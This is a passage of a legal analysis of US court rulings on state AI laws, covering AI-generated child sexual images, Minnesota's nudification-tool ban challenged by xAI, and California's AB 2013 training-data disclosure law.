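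None of the five rulings decides these questions, because none concerned a law against fakes. The best-known challenge to a state law on sexual deepfakes, xAI's suit against Minnesota, contests a ban on software rather than a law against sharing images. Challenges to the laws on sharing are more likely to arise in ordinary prosecutions. The closest established precedents on faked images of real people involve children.

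### Sexual images of children

*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) is the starting point for images made without a real child. A 1996 federal law had banned any picture that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, even if an artist or a computer had produced it entirely. The government argued that such pictures encourage abusers, help them persuade children to cooperate, and make it harder to prosecute people who have images of real children.

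The Supreme Court struck down the ban. Unlike material made with real children, invented images do not record a crime, and circulating them does not prolong a victim's injury. The Court thought the link between such images and later abuse was too indirect to justify a ban that also covered films with literary or artistic value.

The decision has two limits that matter for AI. It did not protect obscene images, which governments may still ban people from distributing, and it left in place a separate ban on altering pictures of identifiable children. The Court remarked that the altered pictures affect the interests of real children and are in that sense closer to the material it had already held unprotected.

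#### Identifiable children

Lower courts have mostly followed that remark. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), a man put his young half-sister's face on a pornographic picture of adults and sent it to her. The Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny rather than treating the picture as automatically unprotected, because nobody had abused a child to make it. The court still upheld the prosecution, given the harm such a picture does to the child whose face it shows. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the Fifth Circuit went further and held that the First Amendment does not protect these composites at all.

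*Anderson* is useful to a state defending a law on fakes of adults because it shows that a fabricated image can cause the kind of harm that justifies a criminal law. The government won under strict scrutiny even though the picture revealed no private fact about the girl and recorded no abuse. But courts give special weight to protecting children, so a case with an adult victim might end differently.

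The New Hampshire Supreme Court reached a different result in *State v. Zidel* (2008). A man had pasted the heads of girls from a summer camp onto the naked bodies of adult women, and the court reversed his convictions for possessing the pictures. It reasoned that the pictures did no demonstrable harm to the girls as long as he merely kept them. That reasoning leaves more room for a law against distribution, because a child can be harmed when other people see the picture.

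#### Invented children and the *Anderegg* case

Federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending some to a child under 16. He allegedly used Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to create sexual images of children who do not exist. Investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many showing child sexual abuse, according to a court filing described by The Independent.

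A federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. The Seventh Circuit affirmed on August 25, 2026. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court relied on *Ashcroft* and on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 case in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone for keeping obscene material at home. The Supreme Court had already rejected the government's reasons for an exception.

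The decision is much narrower than the general right to AI-generated child abuse images that headlines suggested. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026) explains that the decision covers only possession at home of images that do not show a particular child. It does not protect Anderegg from the charges of producing the images, distributing them or sending them to a minor, and the court held the federal statute invalid only as applied to him.

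Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that one concurring judge accepted that precedent required this result but said the courts would benefit from more guidance, given advances in technology. In 2002 the Supreme Court assumed that people could usually distinguish real pictures from invented ones, and realistic AI images make that harder. If investigators cannot tell which pictures show real victims, the government has a stronger practical argument than it had then. Lower courts still cannot overrule *Stanley* or *Ashcroft* on that ground, but the government could reasonably ask the Supreme Court to reconsider the issue.

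The Eighth Circuit was stricter on obscenity in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*. A jury had convicted Seaton of receiving obscene anime images of minors, and he argued that the law could not apply because the images showed no real children. The court answered that obscene images are unprotected whether the child is real or fictional. This does not directly contradict *Anderegg*, because receiving obscene material is a different offense from keeping it at home. In the latest known step in the case, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to review his conviction (Hall and Carpenter, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

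Prosecutors have also used obscenity law when an image combines a real person with an invented child. In June 2026, a federal jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted a man of offenses that included making obscene images with AI. He had used an image website to depict female celebrities as minors suffering sexual abuse, according to the Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man* (2026). Because the charge was obscenity, prosecutors did not have to show that any image depicted a real child.

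#### What this means for state laws

A state can probably punish someone who shares a sexual deepfake of an identifiable child, whether or not the picture is obscene. It can also punish someone who distributes an obscene picture of an invented child. *Ashcroft* protects pictures of invented children that are not obscene, and *Stanley* gives a strong defense to someone who only keeps an obscene one at home.

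State criminal courts must follow the Supreme Court decisions on which the Seventh Circuit relied, though they do not have to follow the Seventh Circuit itself, even in the states it covers (Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin). A state law that bans possession of every realistic computer-generated image of a minor is therefore open to the same challenge that Anderegg won, although the law would remain valid for many of the people to whom it applies.

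### What the Take It Down Act leaves to the states

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers both real images and realistic fakes, which it calls digital forgeries. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must show that a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic picture. They must also show that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it, and that the picture was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors.

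The act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. That duty took effect in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. A state that imposed the same duty would have to show that Section 230, which defeated California's AB 2655, does not block it. Congress avoided this problem because it can make exceptions to its own statute.

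States still have a large role. Federal prosecutors cannot take every case in which one student humiliates another with a deepfake, and state prosecutors need a state law to bring charges. The federal crime covers publication and some threats to publish, but not making a fake and keeping it. The act also gives victims no right to sue the person who published the image, though state law can provide one, as California's has since 2019.

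States can also cover fakes that viewers would recognize as artificial, which the federal definition leaves out. The five rulings on real images offer the least support for laws that do this. The federal act does not make those laws more likely to survive a challenge, since the First Amendment limits Congress and the states alike.

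## Can a state ban the tool that makes sexual deepfakes?

A state can probably ban an app whose purpose is to undress people in photographs without their consent. Minnesota's HF 1606 goes further by making the owner of any easy-to-use image generator liable when a user makes a realistic fake nude with it. The law took effect on August 1, 2026, and xAI is challenging it under the First Amendment. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals. No court has decided whether the law is constitutional.

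### What HF 1606 prohibits

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, which the governor signed on May 7, 2026, defines "nudify" as making an image show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe the body part belongs to the person depicted. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026) lists the intimate parts as "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast", so a picture can break the law without showing anyone naked.

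The act bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify an image with it or nudifying an image for them. It also bars anyone from advertising a service that does this. Services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user are exempt. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, though news reports often give this maximum as the fine itself. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages.

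If a student turns a classmate's yearbook portrait into a nude, most laws on sexual deepfakes would punish him for sending it to the class. HF 1606 would instead make the company behind the software liable as soon as the picture existed, and would not punish the student. Its text makes no exception for a company that did not know what he was doing, or for cases where the classmate had agreed.

### The Grok images

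The legislature first heard about smaller services. In February 2026, three women told a House committee that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual deepfakes of them and dozens of others. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, learned in June 2024 that he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. RAINN, an anti-sexual-violence organization, told the committee that 16 "nudify" websites had received 200 million visits in the first half of 2024.

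Around the start of 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok brought the same ability to a mainstream platform, when X introduced a feature that let users edit a picture and post the result with one click. RAINN cited an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in the first 11 days, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them showed children. The estimate appears to come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It doesn't measure how many images would break HF 1606, because a picture can be sexualized without exposing a body part that the original covered.

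xAI's own figures are also large. In 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Those numbers count what xAI caught, so they show that many people tried to misuse Grok but not how many succeeded. The company forbids users to nudify real people and has sued some who allegedly got around its filters. Several people depicted in Grok images, including children, have sued xAI.

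### What the courts have decided

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27 and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank's *Order* (2026) refused it because the company had waited nearly three months. Before the next hearing the US Justice Department filed a statement. It took no position on an injunction but argued that HF 1606 goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

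| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason | Ruling on free speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 31 | Judge Frank refuses a temporary restraining order | Delay | None |
| September 4 | Judge Frank refuses a preliminary injunction | Delay, no irreparable harm, balance of harms and public interest | None |
| By September 9 | Judge Frank refuses an injunction during the appeal | Delay and no sufficient irreparable harm | None reported |
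| October 2 | The Eighth Circuit grants an injunction during the appeal | None given | None |

In September Frank wrote that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", a finding the Minnesota Attorney General's Office emphasized in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). That finding concerns who would suffer more while the case continues. Frank called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*. AI Challenge Watch notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

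Frank wrote in his order that xAI does not dispute the state's interest in curbing the *generation* of such images, and that sentence could still matter at a later stage. In the passage of its motion that Minnesota quotes, xAI concedes only a "legitimate interest" in stopping people from *disseminating* fake nudes without consent. Minnesota needs the broader interest to justify a ban on the tool, since the ban applies before anyone shares an image.

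Minnesota had a useful comparison on the issue of xAI's delay in suing. Three challengers to the state's new ban on prediction markets, which was due to take effect on the same day as HF 1606, had sued by June 3, early enough for a judge to rule in July. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported that the Eighth Circuit nevertheless gave xAI its injunction in a one-sentence order. The judges may have thought three months was a reasonable time to prepare a suit, or they may have found the free-speech claim strong, but the order gave no reasons.

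The hold may also be narrower than the headlines suggest. xAI had asked the trial court to stop enforcement against xAI, and Ellison is the only defendant in the case. Other companies may still face enforcement, and a person depicted in an image may still be able to sue xAI. In early November, Kosseff described the appeal as still under way.

### Whose speech is a generated image?

Before a court can decide whether HF 1606 restricts too much speech, xAI has to show that its own speech is at stake or that it may assert its users' rights. Minnesota argues that xAI can do neither. xAI's complaint calls Grok's image generator a "tool" and describes its output as pictures "that users create", so by the company's own account, someone else is the speaker. The state also argues that xAI cannot represent those users because it bans and sues the people who make the images the law covers.

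That second argument works for fake nudes, but xAI says the law also covers pictures of people in swimwear and of shirtless men. If xAI is right, the argument doesn't work for those pictures, because the company and its users both want them to stay available.

Minnesota argues more broadly that it regulates a product's function. It relies on decisions about computer code for 3D-printed guns and software that breaks copy protection. It also cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued over a chatbot that had talked with her son before he killed himself. A federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app as a product and let the case go ahead. The parties later settled, as TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) recounts, so no appeals court reviewed that decision.

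AEI, a think tank, argues that *Garcia* was about content, since the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. The same objection applies to HF 1606, because an official can tell whether a generator has broken the law only by looking at the picture, whereas a program that unlocks a DVD does the same thing whatever film is on the disc. If such a law counted as regulating a function, a state could also ban software that draws unflattering pictures of its governor. Minnesota replies that its purpose is to prevent harm and that the law favors no idea. But the Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that a good purpose does not make a law neutral if its text depends on content.

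The state has a stronger argument that the law leaves people free to make the same picture by other means. That argument helps under intermediate scrutiny, but under strict scrutiny the state would still have to show that a milder law would not work.

### Would Section 230 protect xAI?

The known claims in xAI's suit all concern the First Amendment, although X Corp. has used Section 230 against other deepfake laws. xAI may have avoided Section 230 deliberately, because its First Amendment claims could weaken that defense. Section 230 applies only if somebody else provided the image, which is harder to argue the more xAI presents the image as its own expression.

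The argument for immunity is that the user uploads the photograph and writes the instruction, while the generator carries it out. The argument against it is that Grok helps create the content, because it draws the body in the picture. This is especially clear under HF 1606, which applies only when the result shows something the original photograph did not, so the software supplies the part of the image that breaks the law.

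To argue that Grok is not speech, Minnesota's brief quotes *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision that distinguished content from tools that "facilitate the communication and content of others". The quotation gives xAI some help, because the court in *Dyroff* relied on that distinction to grant a website immunity under Section 230. A court would still have to decide whether software that generates a new body in an image resembles the recommendations and email alerts in *Dyroff*, and the comparison seems weak.

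HF 1606 leaves Section 230 unchanged and directs courts to read the act consistently with federal law. This clause adds little protection for the act, since federal law would prevail anyway, but it may matter more to an app store than to xAI. A store that offers another company's nudification app arguably "allows" users to download it, but the store did not make the app or the pictures, so it would have a stronger claim to immunity under Section 230.

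### Lawful pictures

Unlike the laws on real intimate images that courts have upheld, HF 1606 applies even if the person depicted consented, so it covers a woman who uses an app to make a realistic nude of herself. Minnesota answers that she can take a nude photograph instead. That alternative doesn't work for people who want an edited picture because they don't want to pose for a real one, though there may be few of them.

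The list of body parts causes more trouble because it could cover satire. Gizmodo reports that one of xAI's examples was a picture of two governors, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. Minnesota says the law exempts satire because nobody could reasonably mistake a parody for fact. But the state also says in its brief that a user who wants a satirical picture of a shirtless politician may make it in Photoshop. If satire were always exempt, the user would not need to switch programs. The state also accepts that the law applies to a realistic image that puts a fully dressed person in a Speedo, which would include a realistic satirical image of a senator on vacation.

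Another weakness of the Photoshop exemption is that a skilled user can make a fake nude that is just as realistic and humiliating. Minnesota defends the distinction by pointing to scale, since Grok requires no skill and produces an image in seconds. That is a sensible reason to start with automatic tools, and the women who testified supported it. But it does not explain why a person's right to make a lawful picture should depend on how well they can use editing software.

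These problems may not be enough for xAI to win a facial challenge. *Moody* requires weighing them against the law's valid applications, and Minnesota points out that xAI offered no figures on how often people use Grok for protected pictures of this kind. Minnesota overstates its case when it cites *Casillas* as holding that nonconsensual sexual images are unprotected, because the court declined to say so. Still, fake nudes of identifiable children and of adults who did not consent probably account for most of what the law covers, and a state court could reduce the rest by reading "intimate part" narrowly. Minnesota has asked for its own supreme court to decide how to read the term.

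### Liability without knowledge

xAI objects that a company can do everything reasonable to prevent fake nudes and still owe a penalty for each one that gets through. The act has no safe harbor for good-faith efforts, as the complaint argues according to Fortune (2026). xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 images could owe $50 billion, TechSpot reported. That is the maximum, and a judge could order far less, but a cautious company would plan around it by blocking many lawful pictures too.

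Minnesota replies that xAI knows how people use Grok because it counts the violations. The state compares xAI to Grokster, a file-sharing service. In 2005, the Supreme Court allowed copyright owners to sue Grokster, but it based liability on evidence that the company had promoted illegal copying. The comparison fits an app advertised with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want" much better than it fits Grok, whose owner forbids such use. Against xAI, the state would have to rely on facts such as Grok's "Spicy" mode, which xAI's parent company, SpaceX, listed as a risk to investors.

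Kosseff expects the appeal to help settle what an AI company must know before a state can hold it liable. The Eighth Circuit could avoid the question by ruling only on delay. A court could also narrow the act by holding that a company does not "allow" nudification if it takes reasonable steps to stop it.

xAI points to Minnesota's existing deepfake law and the federal Take It Down Act as milder alternatives. Minnesota says those laws help only after the image exists, and RAINN told legislators that more than half of victims do not know who made it. This is a better answer than California or Hawaii had for their election laws, and it justifies putting some duty on toolmakers. But a duty to use reasonable safeguards would also apply before the harm occurs, and Minnesota has not yet shown that such a duty would fail.

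### Beyond Minnesota's borders

A Minnesota court can hear a private suit under HF 1606 if either side lives in the state. The text does not require the person using the tool to be there, so a Minnesotan could apparently sue over a fake that someone in Texas made with a California company's app.

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that states may not control each other's markets. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit kept on hold another Minnesota law, which limited price increases on generic drugs, because it probably regulated sales "wholly outside of Minnesota", according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law* (2025). xAI is not known to have challenged HF 1606 on this ground. If it did, Minnesota could answer that HF 1606, unlike a law on sales between outsiders, addresses harm to someone who lives in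 Minnesota.

xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota before the September ruling, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. So a company can limit what users in one state can do. It has no easy way to tell whether the woman in a photograph uploaded from Texas lives in Minneapolis, and to avoid every possible suit it might have to block the feature everywhere.

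Minnesota's HF 1606 was the first law of its kind in the country, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, and there is no known ruling on a similar ban in another state. Legislators elsewhere who want to copy it have only the Minnesota case as a guide, and the judges in that case have so far ruled on timing and harm.

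## How have AI disclosure laws and broader AI rules fared?

Laws that require AI companies to publish facts about their products have done better in court than election deepfake laws, but the evidence is limited. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit had not ruled by late November. No court ruled on Colorado's AI Act, which covered much more than disclosure, because the legislature repealed it five weeks after xAI sued.

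### What AB 2013 makes developers publish

Since January 1, 2026, developers who offer a generative AI system to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind it on their websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the statute's twelve topics, which require a developer to state:

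- the sources or owners of the datasets, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain material protected by copyright, trademark or patent;
- how many data points they contain, in general ranges if it prefers, and of what types;
- whether they include personal information or aggregate information about consumers;
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose, how and why it cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic data;
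- when it collected the data and when it first used them.

An illustrator may want to know whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, was trained on her drawings. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a training-data summary under California's AB 2013 might give her a source and a period to check, but that the law does not expressly require a list of individual works. The law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, regardless of company size. It exempts some systems built only for security, aircraft operation or national defense.

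AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. A legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. The law firm Jones Walker thinks much will depend on the attorney general's capacity and willingness to act.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, and posted a short summary the next day. PPC Land (2026) reports that this summary helped the company establish standing, because it had partly complied, clearly wanted to disclose nothing more, and faced a state that would not rule out enforcement. California's position is slightly awkward. Its lawyers say that the law asks only for high-level descriptions, but the state would not promise to accept the one xAI had posted.

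### The trade-secret claim

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. A trade secret can count as property, and it loses its value once the owner has to publish it. In its complaint, xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

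Judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret. But the Ninth Circuit requires a company to identify its secrets specifically enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field, and xAI had mostly described AI companies in general. xAI acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap, and it did not allege that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

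xAI can still repair this claim by describing its datasets to the judge in detail, and courts often accept trade-secret evidence under seal. On appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. That is plausible if xAI licensed an unusual archive nobody else has thought of using, but much less so for a category such as public internet data, which it has already disclosed. California replies that xAI has yet to name one secret it would have to reveal.

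### Why the judge saw commercial speech

xAI also argued that California was compelling it to speak and that the law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny. Bernal agreed that this was the starting point. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a law that makes a business give information directly to the public generally faces strict scrutiny unless the information is commercial speech.

Commercial speech is usually defined as speech that proposes a sale, which a summary of training data does not do. Bernal relied on a broader approach that the Ninth Circuit took in 2025 in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, under which a required disclosure can be commercial if it gives people information about an "actual or potential" transaction. Bernal reasoned that the summaries required by AB 2013 do this because people can use them to choose between AI models. For example, before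 relying on a model for medical questions, a user might want to know whether it was trained on certain medical data.

xAI suspected a political purpose and argued that California wanted to influence its models' output, citing a legislative document that mentioned data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases." Bernal answered that the phrase came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute suggests an attempt to control a model's output. xAI also argued that the exemptions for security and defense made the law content-based. The Institute for Law & AI considers this argument weak because the exemptions depend on a system's purpose.

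California may have weakened Bernal's reasoning on this point by arguing on appeal that the summaries help people work out where a system's biases or limitations come from. A buyer can have an ordinary reason to care about bias, for instance if a medical model learned mostly from men's records. But xAI can now cite the state's own lawyers, as well as a labor federation, when it says the law is about bias.

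### Which test he applied

Courts apply either the lenient Zauderer test or the stricter *Central Hudson* test, named after a 1980 case, to required commercial disclosures. *Central Hudson* is a form of intermediate scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026), by Sokhansanj and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, explains that judges disagree about when to use each test. Some apply Zauderer to any factual and uncontroversial disclosure, while a minority would limit it to laws that prevent deception.

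Judge Bernal said he might be inclined to find AB 2013's disclosures factual and uncontroversial. He still applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. xAI had proposed *Zauderer* as the standard for commercial speech in its fallback argument. PPC Land wrongly calls *Zauderer* the stricter test.

California did reasonably well under *Central Hudson*. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but he noted that satisfying consumers' curiosity is generally not a substantial interest by itself. Later evidence might also show that the summaries are of little use, or that the state demands more than it needs. Because of those doubts, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win.

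Bernal's order is most open to criticism for treating the lack of evidence as a weakness in xAI's case. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state has to justify its law, and in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) the Supreme Court held that the government keeps that burden when a free-speech plaintiff asks for a preliminary injunction. If nobody yet knows whether AB 2013 demands too much, an appeals court could decide that California, rather than xAI, failed to prove its case.

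### The vagueness claim

xAI complained that the statute does not define "dataset" or "data point". Bernal pointed out that the company used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. He admitted that "high-level summary" might be unclear by itself, but found that the twelve topics made it precise enough.

The list of topics is not exhaustive, and xAI said it could not know what else the state might demand. Bernal replied that a law can be clear enough with no list at all, so an incomplete list is probably sufficient. This is his least satisfying answer on vagueness, because a developer who covers all twelve topics could still face a claim that it left something out. The state could mostly fix this by declaring that covering the twelve topics is enough.

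Bernal left two other questions open. He wanted more evidence before deciding whether the law's references to "training" and "development" data mean different things. He also did not need to decide whether a company must report on systems it licenses from somebody else, because xAI had brought an as-applied challenge and had not said that it offers any such systems.

### The appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May 2026 that the order was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California answered in July that AB 2013 concerns "classic commercial speech", a phrase quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A week later the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief on the need for transparency. It argued that large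 companies control what the public can learn about their AI systems, and that laws like this one help people decide "as both consumers and citizens". The reference to citizens is not entirely helpful to California, which needs the court to see the summaries as information for customers.

The court heard argument on November 18. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. Her question raised a real problem with the state's theory, because almost any fact about a company might help someone decide whether to buy from it. A single question is still weak evidence of how a judge will vote.

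As of November 28, the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision in the appeal, which concerns only the preliminary injunction. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the trial court case until the appeal ends.

### Product facts and compelled opinions

A series of decisions about other products probably answers Forrest's question. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled for X Corp. against a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate content. The trial judge had applied Zauderer. The appeals court held that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, because the law required companies to address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", such as hate speech and misinformation, in categories the state had chosen. The court suggested that California could still require a company to publish its terms of service and existing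 moderation policies. The state settled in early 2025 and agreed not to enforce the challenged reporting rules.

The Ninth Circuit also blocked a California law requiring online businesses to report on the risks their services pose to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the law would have made companies give an opinion about what content is harmful. In 2019, by contrast, the same court let Berkeley require retailers to give notice that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose people to radiation above federal guidelines. Although people disagreed about the danger, the notice did not make retailers take sides in a heated political dispute.

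Courts can still strike down a factual disclosure if scientists dispute it. They have done so with cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest an informal pattern in which judges are more suspicious of a disclosure that presents a product as harmful than of one that tells users how it works.

#### The climate ruling

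The most important recent decision came on November 9, 2026, nine days before the xAI argument, when the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate disclosure laws for large companies. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) describes the ruling as a partial victory for the business groups that sued. Its headline is too broad, because the court let the state enforce some of the most basic requirements.

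SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The Ninth Circuit treated these figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The court accepted that the state has a substantial interest in giving investors accurate data.

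From 2027, SB 253 would also have required companies to report the emissions of suppliers, customers and others they do not control. The court held that this information was about other people's conduct and was not commercial speech. The requirement probably failed strict scrutiny because companies would have to collect figures from outsiders or estimate them from industry averages, and neither method was accurate enough to justify the burden. California could instead have published its own estimates or encouraged voluntary reports.

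The other law, SB 261, required companies to report how climate change might affect their finances. The court distinguished these reports from records of past emissions because companies would have had to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should influence their strategy. SB 261 also probably failed strict scrutiny.

The ruling is preliminary. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that the trial court has not decided the merits and that either side may ask the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. The trial judge must also decide whether the rule on other companies' emissions can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it cannot, the state will probably lose the power to enforce the parts that survived.

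#### A notice about prices

Under a 2025 New York law, businesses that use customers' personal data to set individual prices must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." In *National Retail Federation v. James*, retailers argued that the notice was misleading and would alarm shoppers for no good reason. Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, applied the Zauderer test, found the notice factual and uncontroversial, and dismissed the suit in October 2025. That is the latest known ruling in the case.

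New York dictates the exact wording of its notice, whereas AB 2013 lets developers write their own summaries. But the New York notice is either true or false of a given price and appears beside that price, and sellers do not have to say whether they think such pricing is fair. Rakoff also did not limit Zauderer to laws against deception, so a judge in New York may review an AI disclosure requirement more leniently than Bernal did in California.

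| What the company must disclose | Court | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-moderation reports in the state's categories | Ninth Circuit, 2024 | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Risks that online services pose to children | Ninth Circuit, 2024 | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Phone radiation notice | Ninth Circuit, 2019 | Zauderer | Allowed |
| Emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy | Ninth Circuit, November 2026 | Intermediate scrutiny | Allowed for now |
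| Emissions by suppliers and customers | Ninth Circuit, November 2026 | Strict scrutiny | Blocked for now |
| Financial risks from climate change | Ninth Circuit, November 2026 | Strict scrutiny | Blocked for now |
| Use of personal data to set a price | Federal trial court in Manhattan, October 2025 | Zauderer | Suit dismissed |
| Summary of AI training data | Federal trial court in California, March 2026 | Intermediate scrutiny | Allowed for now |

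In these rulings, courts generally favor disclosures that a company can make from its own records, about something it has already done, when buyers or investors could use the information. A state risks losing if its law requires a company to predict the future, measure what other people do, or describe itself in politically disputed terms.

Most of AB 2013 is on the safer side of that line. A developer knows when it collected its data and whether it paid for them. Whether the data include copyrighted material is a little harder to answer, because it calls for a legal conclusion about other people's work, though any large collection taken from the web almost certainly includes some. Explaining how a dataset serves the system's purpose takes some judgment, but only about the developer's own product.

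The climate ruling should therefore help California, and it binds the judges hearing xAI's appeal unless the full court sets it aside. Under the ruling, a state can have a substantial interest in informing the market even without evidence of deception, since the court rejected California's claim that the emissions reports would prevent misleading speech. xAI can answer that investors already use data about companies, while California has not yet shown how many people would choose a chatbot based on information about its datasets.

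The state's theory is weakest for developers who sell nothing. AB 2013 covers free systems and has no general exemption for models that anyone can download. A student who substantially modifies such a model and posts it for the public apparently has to publish a summary, even though there may be no transaction that the summary could inform. xAI cannot easily make that objection for itself because it sells access to Grok, but another developer could.

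### Disclosure laws that nobody has challenged

No known lawsuit challenges the laws on chatbot notices, provenance labels or synthetic performers in advertising. Some of these laws would be easier for a state to defend than others.

New York's rule on synthetic performers looks the safest. It covers advertisements, the kind of speech the Zauderer test was first applied to, and viewers may well assume that a person praising a product is real. An advertiser might still object to the size or wording of a particular label.

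A notice that a chatbot is software is also a plain fact about a service. California's older bot law is more open to legal challenge because it covers bots that seek votes as well as sales. A campaign volunteer who runs a bot that argues about a ballot measure is not offering the public a product, so a judge could apply strict scrutiny to the part of the law that covers votes.

Provenance labels raise the question of whose speech must carry the disclosure. The provider of an image generator can fairly describe California's required hidden mark as information about its tool, but the marked picture may be a user's political cartoon. A hidden mark interferes with a cartoon much less than the full-screen label that caused California's election law to fail in court. A user who wants to publish anonymously might still object if the mark revealed more than the tool's name.

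Laws on the most powerful AI models are a harder case. California's SB 53 requires developers of these models to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. The Ninth Circuit suggested that states could make social media companies publish policies they already follow, and requiring an AI developer to publish its existing safety policy is much the same. But an assessment of how likely a future model is to cause a catastrophe is more like the climate-risk reports that the same court blocked. The states could argue that developers already make such assessments and that the laws only make them public, but this depends on how closely the required contents match a developer's existing practice.

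Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has required employers to state in mass layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The statement goes to the people losing their jobs rather than to customers. An employer that replaced its call center with software can answer easily, but one that cut staff because its customers had started using AI would have to decide whether that counts as "involved."

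### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, went well beyond disclosure. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, health care and education. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on race, sex and other protected traits.

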